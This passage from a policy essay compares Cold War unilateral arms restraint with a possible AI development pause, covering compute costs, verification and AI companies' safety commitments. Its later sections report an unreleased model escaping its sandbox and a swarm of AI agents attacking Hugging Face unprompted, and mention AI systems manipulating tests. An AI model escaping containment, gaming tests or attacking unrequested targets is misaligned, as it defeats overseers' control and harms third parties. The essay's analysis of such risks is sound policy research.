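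Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and each extension was a bigger sacrifice than the last because the Americans were still learning from their tests. If receivers respond to accumulating sacrifice, as the signalling models suggest they should, Washington should have become steadily less dismissive. American officials' statements show little sign of this. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August 1986, a year after it began, a State Department spokesman repeated that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the American government's foreign broadcast monitoring service, thought the speech was aimed mainly at Western critics of Reagan's policy.

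Better verification did not persuade the United States to join the testing halt either. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if it joined, American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to resolve doubts about cheating. Soviet governments had refused such inspections for decades, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen. The following summer, private American scientists set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site. Doubts about Soviet compliance cannot have been the main obstacle, because the administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviets had stopped.

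Gorbachev found this exasperating. "Well, if it is propaganda, then why not catch Gorbachev at his word," he asked visiting members of Congress in April 1986, in remarks published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. The challenge was reasonable, but a government that values its tests has to give them up to find out whether the other side means what it says.

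Documents released since then suggest that both governments were more serious in private than they appeared in public. Soviet officials preparing for the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 listed a joint moratorium among their possible proposals, according to Hoover Press' *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. The Soviet government may also have wanted a test ban partly for its propaganda value. Reagan's diaries show that he reacted favourably to the wider disarmament plan Gorbachev proposed in January 1986, and he had his administration study it seriously.

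The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year. In almost 19 months of restraint, Gorbachev had not persuaded the United States to pause its own tests for even a month. The two governments did begin formal talks on testing that November.

### Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons

President Nixon's decision on 25 November 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme should have convinced Moscow, if destroying weapons is convincing. Nixon's public papers record him saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, by the arms control scholar Leitenberg, recounts how the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal.

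The Soviet Union did almost the opposite. Between 1969 and 1971 it decided to build a new and much larger programme, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The programme ran for about twenty years and used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. In public, Moscow appeared to be following the American example. It first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and signed the treaty in April 1972. Another state judging only by declarations and signatures would have thought the Soviet Union sincere.

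It is harder to establish what Soviet officials believed about the United States. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation around former American germ warfare buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists who had worked in the secret Soviet programme later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend KGB briefings. The briefers told them that the Americans were still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. One Soviet theory held that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which a tour of an empty building could not disprove.

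American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme describes false stories it spread that the United States was secretly making such weapons after 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the book's finding that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever". American intelligence was apparently persuading Moscow that the weapons still existed while another part of the government was destroying them in front of the press.

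Disbelief was probably only part of the explanation. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had access to enough raw information to know that the American programme was over. Other people had their own reasons to want a Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, worried about how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. He reportedly remarked that the Communist Party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

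Some colleagues of Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, thought germ weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their argument. Smirnov therefore had a motive to present the decision as a fraud, and Zilinskas thinks he probably did. Signals of restraint reach a government through people whose budgets depend on the threat, and those people are likely to dispute them.

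The signal was also weaker than it looked, because Nixon's administration thought biological weapons had little military use. And the United States kept its biologists, universities and drug companies, which Soviet officials feared more than the old stockpile. Those officials greatly respected American technology and worried about what genetic engineering could do. Similarly, an AI developer that scrapped some of its chips would still have its methods and researchers.

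All Soviet documents on the programme from the time remain classified. This account of Soviet motives rests on interviews with people who were not senior enough to attend the decisive meetings, and Zilinskas presents much of it as inference.

### Gorbachev's troop and tank cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years and without asking for anything in return. He would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions stationed there. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, calculated that this would remove more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe. Western governments had long feared a surprise attack by those divisions.

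American intelligence had not expected the cut. Two weeks earlier, analysts had written that Moscow preferred to negotiate mutual reductions and might pass off a reorganisation as a cut. Douglas MacEachin, who ran Soviet analysis at the CIA, was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that anyone who had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier would have been told they were "crazy", according to documents published in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008).

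The early reaction was guarded. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that military sources worried the "gift" would lull American allies into spending less on defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts "encouraging but vague". President-elect George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev he needed time to review the issues. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later described the speech as largely rhetorical and said he had opposed an early summit because it would help Soviet propaganda.

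By April 1989 American intelligence analysts were openly divided. Some thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space, after which the Soviet Union might return to its old behaviour. Others saw a lasting change in how it defined its interests. Both groups knew about the same speech and cuts, but they disagreed about what type of sender the Soviet Union was.

The Soviet withdrawals were fairly easy to track. In the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, written in autumn 1989, American analysts judged them to be real. Up to 2,800 tanks and three tank divisions had left Eastern Europe, about half of what Gorbachev had promised.

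But the Soviets were not destroying the tanks, although several of their generals had said they would. Marshal Akhromeyev said in January 1989 that all 5,000 would be destroyed, but by May the chief of the general staff was reserving the right to keep them. Many of the tanks replaced older models in units inside the Soviet Union, and there were signs that Moscow planned to store others beyond the Ural mountains. Much of the artillery from the departing divisions stayed in Eastern Europe with the units that remained. Moscow had no formal obligation to continue and could change the plan.

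The cuts were therefore much more reversible than Gorbachev's officials had claimed, but they still reassured the American analysts on the point that mattered most to them. Without those tanks near the front, the Soviet Union would need a long mobilisation before it could launch a major offensive, and the West would have time to notice. The analysts cared more about this extra warning than about whether Moscow melted the tanks down or parked them a thousand miles away. The governments that negotiated the Iran deal similarly valued a longer breakout time.

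In May 1989 Bush proposed that each superpower limit its forces stationed in Europe to about 275,000, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty capping their tanks and other heavy weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton think that a more forthcoming American response could have brought much larger reductions, and that Bush's caution wasted at least a year. Soviet documents support the view that Gorbachev was sincere. He told the Politburo in private that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and he wanted to cut this spending as well as build trust. It is less certain that he could have delivered everything his advisers had in mind, since parts of the Soviet military were unhappy with what he had already announced.

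### South Africa, the 1991 withdrawals and anti-satellite tests

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 but did not disclose the programme until 1993. It then still had to prove that it had dismantled the bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used production records, equipment and interviews to work out whether it had accounted for all its bomb material. The government had destroyed many of the design documents, which made a revival harder but also removed evidence. It kept the enriched uranium, under inspection.

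The United States and the Soviet Union needed almost no persuasion to withdraw nuclear weapons in 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Gorbachev, whom Bush had telephoned in advance, announced matching steps on 5 October. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) quotes experts who call this the most "spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the nuclear arms race. Neither side had agreed to inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises.

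Gorbachev's reply included a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The United States followed with its own moratorium in October 1992, though it had refused a very similar offer for a year and a half in the 1980s.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that hit satellites. Such tests scatter debris through orbit, as a Russian one had done five months before. The pledge was easy to verify, but the United States gave up little by making it, because it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and kept the missiles that could do it. Dozens of other governments, most of them friendly to Washington, made the same promise. That December 155 countries supported a United Nations resolution calling for such commitments, but Russia and China, the rivals who mattered most, voted against it.

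### What separates success from failure

| Case | What the sender gave up | How fast it could come back | How easily the rival could check | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests | Two weeks for a poorly prepared test | Easily in the atmosphere, poorly underground | Stopped too, for 34 months |
| Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Probably months | Easily | Signed a treaty within eight weeks |
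| Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | Weeks | Fairly well | Kept testing |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Germ weapons and military laboratories | Uncertain, since the expertise remained | Poorly | Signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet cuts, 1988 | Troops, tanks and forward positions | Only with a long mobilisation | Easily | Hesitated, then negotiated cuts |
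| South Africa, around 1990 | Six bombs | Uncertain, since the uranium remained | Only with extensive inspections | No rival was asked to match it |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons | Quickly for stored weapons, slowly for dismantled ones | Poorly | Matched them in eight days |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Quickly | Easily | Allies joined, Russia and China did not |

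Reversibility is a poor predictor of how these cases turned out. Of the four that left the restraining state's capability intact, rivals matched two and rejected two. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons involved the most thorough destruction by either superpower and had the worst result. The distinction between reversible and irreversible restraint is also less clear than it seems, because the Soviets stored tanks they had promised to scrap, and the United States kept its biologists after destroying the weapons.

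Verification better explains what rivals believed. Governments seldom argued for long about whether the other side had stopped when a breach would have been obvious, as with atmospheric tests or tank divisions in East Germany, but they argued constantly about underground tests and germ laboratories. McDonnell, who compared the 1958 moratorium with two other Cold War episodes, likewise found that cooperation lasted longer when cheating was hard to conceal. However, verification makes restraint believable but does not give the rival a reason to copy it. The United States could check Gorbachev's test moratorium fairly well and still declined to join, while Gorbachev matched the 1991 withdrawals without any agreed inspections.

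Prior hostility probably matters too, though it seems to slow reciprocation more than prevent it. The quickest response, in 1991, came when relations were at their warmest. But Khrushchev signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and he and Eisenhower had begun the first moratorium while thoroughly distrusting each other.

Timing best explains why some offers were accepted and others rejected. Twice, a government rejected an offer and then accepted nearly the same one a few years later. Khrushchev turned down a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959 and signed one in 1963. The United States refused to join a Soviet test moratorium in 1985 and stopped testing in 1992, after another Soviet moratorium. The offers had hardly changed, so the difference must lie mostly in what the receiving government wanted. This explanation can become circular, since it is easy to say afterwards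 that the time was right. It is useful only if the signs are visible in advance, such as a rival that has just finished its own round of tests or has begun to worry more about a third country.

This fits Kydd's model, in which a receiver that would rather compete does not reciprocate even a convincing gesture. The Reagan administration preferred to keep testing. A longer Soviet pause would have been stronger evidence about Gorbachev, but the administration's decision did not depend on what it thought of him.

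Eight cases cannot settle the question. They are well known partly because they ended dramatically, and historians may never have noticed small gestures that a rival ignored. Three of the eight involve Gorbachev, so they are not independent tests. The purely reversible cases all concern weapons tests, while the clearest case of destruction concerns biological weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of reversibility from the effect of the weapon. Each outcome also had several causes, and a historian who gave more weight to the Berlin crisis or the Soviet economy could explain most of them with little reference to signals.

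The test moratoria were also safer to join than an AI pause may be, because either government could misjudge the other and still deter an attack. When the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, they gained some months of data, but the United States could still retaliate with the weapons it already had. A government that expected a short lead in AI to become decisive would have no such protection if its rival resumed first, and no government in these eight cases took that kind of risk on a promise alone.

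## Estimates of what a halt costs and what outsiders can see

When the superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons, each had a fair idea of what the other was giving up, and instruments could detect most breaches. A rival judging an AI pause also needs to know what the developer is giving up and whether a breach could be detected. Company accounts published in 2026 make the financial cost easier to estimate. They suggest that a leading developer could pause for several months without losing money by renting out its chips. Leaving the chips idle would lose money but make the pause much easier for outsiders to see.

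### How developers use their chips

Before a developer starts the training run that produces a new model, it runs many smaller experiments to find which methods and data work best. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, which puts research and training at about 60% of the total. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, and only a small part to the final training runs of released models. A pause limited to large training runs could therefore leave most research chips working as before.

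Anthropic disclosed more in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. The prospectus listed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

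Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). At that share, a pause that exempted safety research would still free most of the research chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving many of them to other work. In their illustration, a company cuts research that improves capabilities from about two-thirds of its compute to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

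### A month of idle chips and a month of sales

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That is about $1.87 billion a month. If research took 60% of it, as in 2025, research compute cost about $1.12 billion a month.

Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its $630 billion in long-term compute contracts, so it has to pay for most of its computing whether or not it uses the chips. A month of idleness therefore costs about as much cash as a month of research. The company also loses the research and the chance to earn money from the chips.

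| Use of the research chips for one month | Income | Income minus the $1.12 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Research, as usual | None yet | −$1.12 billion |
| Left idle | None | −$1.12 billion |
| Rented out at half of what Anthropic pays | $0.56 billion | −$0.56 billion |
| Rented out at what Anthropic pays | $1.12 billion | 0 |
| Serving customers, at the 2025 rate of income | $1.87 billion | +$0.75 billion |
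| Serving customers, at the rate of spring 2026 | $6.96 billion | +$5.84 billion |

In 2025, each dollar of compute that served customers brought in about $1.67. Under the last row's assumption that a third of Anthropic's compute served customers in the second quarter of 2026, each dollar brought in $6.21. Anthropic could not earn that much in practice, because it would have to sell nearly three times as much as before without lowering its prices. Even at the more cautious 2025 rate, a pause would improve the company's cash position.

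There are probably buyers for some of this compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic was so short of chips in the third quarter that it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, according to the research firm Sacra.

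But if all the leading developers paused together, their freed chips would reach the market at the same time and prices would fall. If one developer paused alone and rented its chips to a competitor, the competitor could use them to train a better model, and the pause would then do little to slow the industry as a whole.

Money would become a more serious problem in a long pause. Anthropic's compute bill rose to $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). At that level, idle research chips would cost nearly $2 billion a month. The $122 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments could cover this for about five years if nothing else changed. But the company has signed contracts for far more compute than it uses today, and it needs rapidly growing revenue to pay for them.

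That growth depends on having competitive models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on a period when its models were weaker than competitors'. Revenue rose 45%, after rising nearly 150% the quarter before. He also mentions seasonal effects, and growth tends to slow as a company gets bigger, so nobody can say how much revenue the weaker models cost. But each ten percentage points of growth that quarter were worth $1.16 billion, about as much as a month of research compute cost in the spring.

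Anthropic's choices suggest it values research more than the extra sales. According to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a digest of a podcast interview, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company would not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that made it harder to serve customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. A rival can infer that a pause would hurt such a company, but the accounts do not show how much.

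The financial cost would mean even less to a government. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at close to $40 billion a year. If research took 60% of both, the two companies' research chips would cost $4.5 billion a month, which is less than the United States spends on defence in two days. Officials in Beijing would probably care more about how much of its lead the United States was giving up.

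### What a pause does to the American lead

Finke takes the seven-month estimate of that lead from Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. Emberson compared when American and Chinese models reached the same level on an index that combines many capability tests. The gap averaged seven months from 2023 onwards and ranged from four to 14 months. The index covers models that outsiders can test, so it may miss stronger ones that companies have not released.

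If Chinese developers kept up their speed, each month of an American pause would shorten the American lead by a month. But they learn a lot from American models and might slow down when there was less to learn. Applying Gan's simplified formula for copying to a seven-month lead gives a rough idea of how much difference this would make.

| Length of the American pause | Lead left if Chinese developers keep their speed | Lead left if they slow down as in Gan's model |
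|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2.7 months |
| 12 months | None, China is 5 months ahead | 0.5 months |

In the same model, the United States would regain half of what it had lost about six months after resuming at its old speed. A three-month pause would therefore be a modest and partly temporary sacrifice. But if the true lead were only four months, a six-month pause could put China two months ahead.

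The AI Futures Project uses a similar argument to recommend that the United States slow its own companies before it has a deal with China. Chinese companies would have less to steal, and they would have weaker American models to distil, which means using a model's outputs to train another. This would make a pause safer but less persuasive. If Chinese officials believed that an American halt would slow their own developers too, they would see it as less of a sacrifice.

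### What a rival can see from outside

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compute is suited to monitoring because it is easy to detect, easy to count and comes from few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each controlled good that can help make nuclear weapons has between six and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines for such a project, and sales records give a rough count of the chips.

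A rival can learn much less from these signs about what the chips are doing, since a data centre that switches from training to serving customers may use a similar amount of power. Knowing who owns the chips does not help much either. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of their compute from other companies.

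The national total is even less informative. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many other chips in the United States would still be busy even if every leading laboratory stopped its research.

New chips would also keep arriving during a pause. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Even if an American pause were real, a Chinese analyst watching from outside could see more data centres, more chips and higher power use than before it began.

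If a developer switched off its chips, its power use would fall sharply and a rival might notice. But a month with idle chips would cost Anthropic $1.12 billion more than a month of renting them out at cost. A developer therefore has a financial reason to pause by renting out its chips, which outsiders find harder to confirm. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) concludes that nearly any limit less extreme than shutting off the chips requires verified reports of how companies use them.

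Research on data and algorithms can continue without large training runs, and it is even harder to spot because it requires fewer chips at a time. A competitor would eventually notice that a paused developer had stopped releasing better models. But the developer might keep releasing models it had trained before the pause, and a long gap between releases can also mean that a project has gone badly.

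### Why governments resist close inspection

Inspectors could learn more by going inside the data centres. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), explains why governments find such inspections hard to accept for some technologies and not others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone does not prevent arms control. The paper focuses on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

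If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to examine a site closely to find a violation. If the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Arms control is hardest when both are true, because governments are then least willing to grant the access inspectors need.

Battleships were relatively easy to limit in the 1920s because they were easy to tell apart from cargo ships. Limiting the use of AI chips during a pause would be much harder, because inspectors would need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, and both might be entirely civilian. The same data centre could also hold bank and hospital records, or run software for an intelligence agency.

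In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring a state's compliance can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to reassure the rival without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no such level exists. Khrushchev kept inspectors out for fear of exposing Soviet weakness. American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq during the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

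Both the United States and China would have reasons to fear inspections. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory might learn training methods that would help Chinese companies catch up, or find a way to copy a model's weights. American inspectors in China might learn exactly how far behind its developers were. Either side could also use what it learned about the other's data centres to plan an attack on them.

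Software might make this trade-off easier than it was for missiles, since a computer can reveal one fact without revealing everything else. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. An auditor would learn whether a chip was busy but nothing about the work it was doing. That protects the developer's secrets, but it is not enough to verify a pause in which chips may stay busy serving customers, because the auditor would have to see more to tell what kind of work a chip was doing.

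### Proposals for checking what chips are doing

Dean and Larsen want companies to keep a log of every job that runs on their chips, with details such as who started it and what data it used. Each company would classify the jobs, add up the compute in each category and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. They also want companies to publish the figures in a document, such as a financial disclosure, that carries penalties for false statements.

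Capability research is hard to classify because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but a limit on compute would then also restrict safety research and service to customers. Each exemption reduces what the developer gives up in a pause, but makes the pause less credible by giving the rival one more category of work to worry about.

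Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a statement quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Its July snapshot shows that a leading developer can produce such figures about itself. Outsiders have not yet shown that they could catch a developer determined to falsify them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would be a step towards testing whether they could.

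Dean and Larsen argue that their basic audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet tried the system at a leading laboratory.

If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a developer that claimed to have stopped capability research could still be doing about a tenth as much of it as the developer in Dean and Larsen's example does without a pause. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so 6% of today's spending is roughly what the whole company spent two years ago. A competitor might accept the risk of hidden research for a few months, but a government that feared a decisive breakthrough might not, particularly if new methods made each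 chip more productive.

An error of this size matters less for a limit than for a complete halt. In a summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that holding capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If auditors missed another 6% of compute, the company would be doing 40% more research than it reported, but still far less than usual. They think the year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

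In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud examined whether a developer could hand over its training records and saved copies of a model to prove which data the model was trained on. In experiments on small language models, their methods caught many kinds of false record. But such checks apply only to runs that the developer has declared. To verify a pause, a rival needs to know that there are no undeclared runs, which requires a reliable account of all the chips.

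Belfield would build this account gradually, starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number. Random audits and sales tracking would follow, and later perhaps security features on the chips. Eventually, international inspectors would check the data centres. He warns that building these institutions may take years or decades. Nuclear inspectors had decades of practice before they had to account for South Africa's bomb material, but the inspectors of a pause that began in 2027 would have almost none.

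### Whether verification can replace trust

The legal scholar Shlomit Wagman thinks the United States and China can restrain AI without trusting each other. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible but wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each government complies out of self-interest.

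Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and slow or pause certain work when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her examples include AI systems doing much more AI research, AI systems trying to manipulate tests in increasingly sophisticated ways, and unusual increases in compute. Companies can already measure some of these signs. In the same July week, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work accounted for about 12% of its research compute.

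Her approach avoids the hardest part of the signalling problem, because neither government has to work out what type of rival it faces. It also fits the repeated games, in which even an opportunist complies if its rival can detect cheating and respond in time. But the Financial Action Task Force has an easier job in one respect, because governments can spend years pressing a country to improve its controls on money laundering, while an AI agreement might leave them only months to respond.

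One objection is that inspectors can verify what a developer is doing today but not what it will decide next year. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A paused AI developer could likewise resume development openly with inspectors still in place.

Wagman could answer that each side needs only enough warning to react. That works as long as the response window stays open, but in Gan's model the window narrows during a pause, so monitoring that is adequate in the first month may be too weak in the twentieth.

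Contracts for future chips offer some evidence about what a developer will do next year. Even if Anthropic sincerely paused tomorrow, it would still owe about $441 billion under agreements it cannot cancel, and new capacity would keep arriving. Its ability to resume would grow even while inspectors confirmed every day that it was training nothing. Rivals would have more reason to expect a long pause if a developer had arranged to defer deliveries for as long as the pause lasted.

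## How AI companies have made, matched and withdrawn promises of restraint

Rivals can also judge a developer by how it has treated its earlier promises. The leading AI companies have been promising restraint since 2018 and have rewritten some of their most important commitments. They have also held back a chatbot, halted training and let outside evaluators into their offices. Competitors have copied some of these steps, mostly those that don't slow anyone down.

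### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. CSET counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as a cost of waiting. Anthropic also gave up the chance to introduce the public to a new kind of product, and OpenAI became famous for doing so.

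There is no sign that any competitor slowed down in return. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. But competitors had no real opportunity to reciprocate, because Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision until March 2023, when the wait was ending. Private restraint can improve a company's record, but it cannot prompt rivals to hold back at the time.

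Anthropic's restraint lasted only until a competitor released something similar. After that, waiting could no longer delay the race and would only have put Anthropic further behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still points to decisions of this kind, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

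### Written promises and their exits

OpenAI made the most generous promise on paper. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

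A careful competitor that believed this promise would have less reason to hurry, because OpenAI would help it instead of trying to overtake it. But OpenAI decides whether a competitor is close enough to AGI and shares its values, and it has set no penalty for deciding that none qualifies. It has competed with Anthropic since Anthropic was founded in 2021.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI systems into levels of danger and set stricter safety measures for higher levels. In it, Anthropic made its best-known promise, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" of its own whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the required safety measures. Many readers concluded that Anthropic would pause even if other developers did not, and the company was partly responsible for that impression. However, Anthropic could always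 revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, which moved away from this kind of binding commitment. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old policy, so competitors never found out whether it would have kept its word. They can reasonably assume that it might revise its next promise too.

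In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exit clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

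These exits resemble the conditional strategies in the repeated games, but they carry a weaker threat than resuming a race. A developer that lowers its own safeguards puts everyone at more risk, but a reckless competitor may not care, so the exits do little to discourage recklessness. Their main benefit is probably that a company will promise more if it knows it can get out. A promise with a published exit is also at least more honest than one the company would quietly abandon.

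### From the July statement to OpenAI's first halt

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

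Within weeks, OpenAI did slow down alone. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The halt lasted two weeks, according to Miranda (2026) in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*.

OpenAI's competitors did not announce halts in response. The accidents that led OpenAI to stop seem to have influenced Amodei more than the halt itself. In an essay the following month, he called on every frontier company to act as if one of these accidents, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, had happened to it.

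### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

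He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that it is following its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

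Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and need government support, which fits Felstead's warning about antitrust law.

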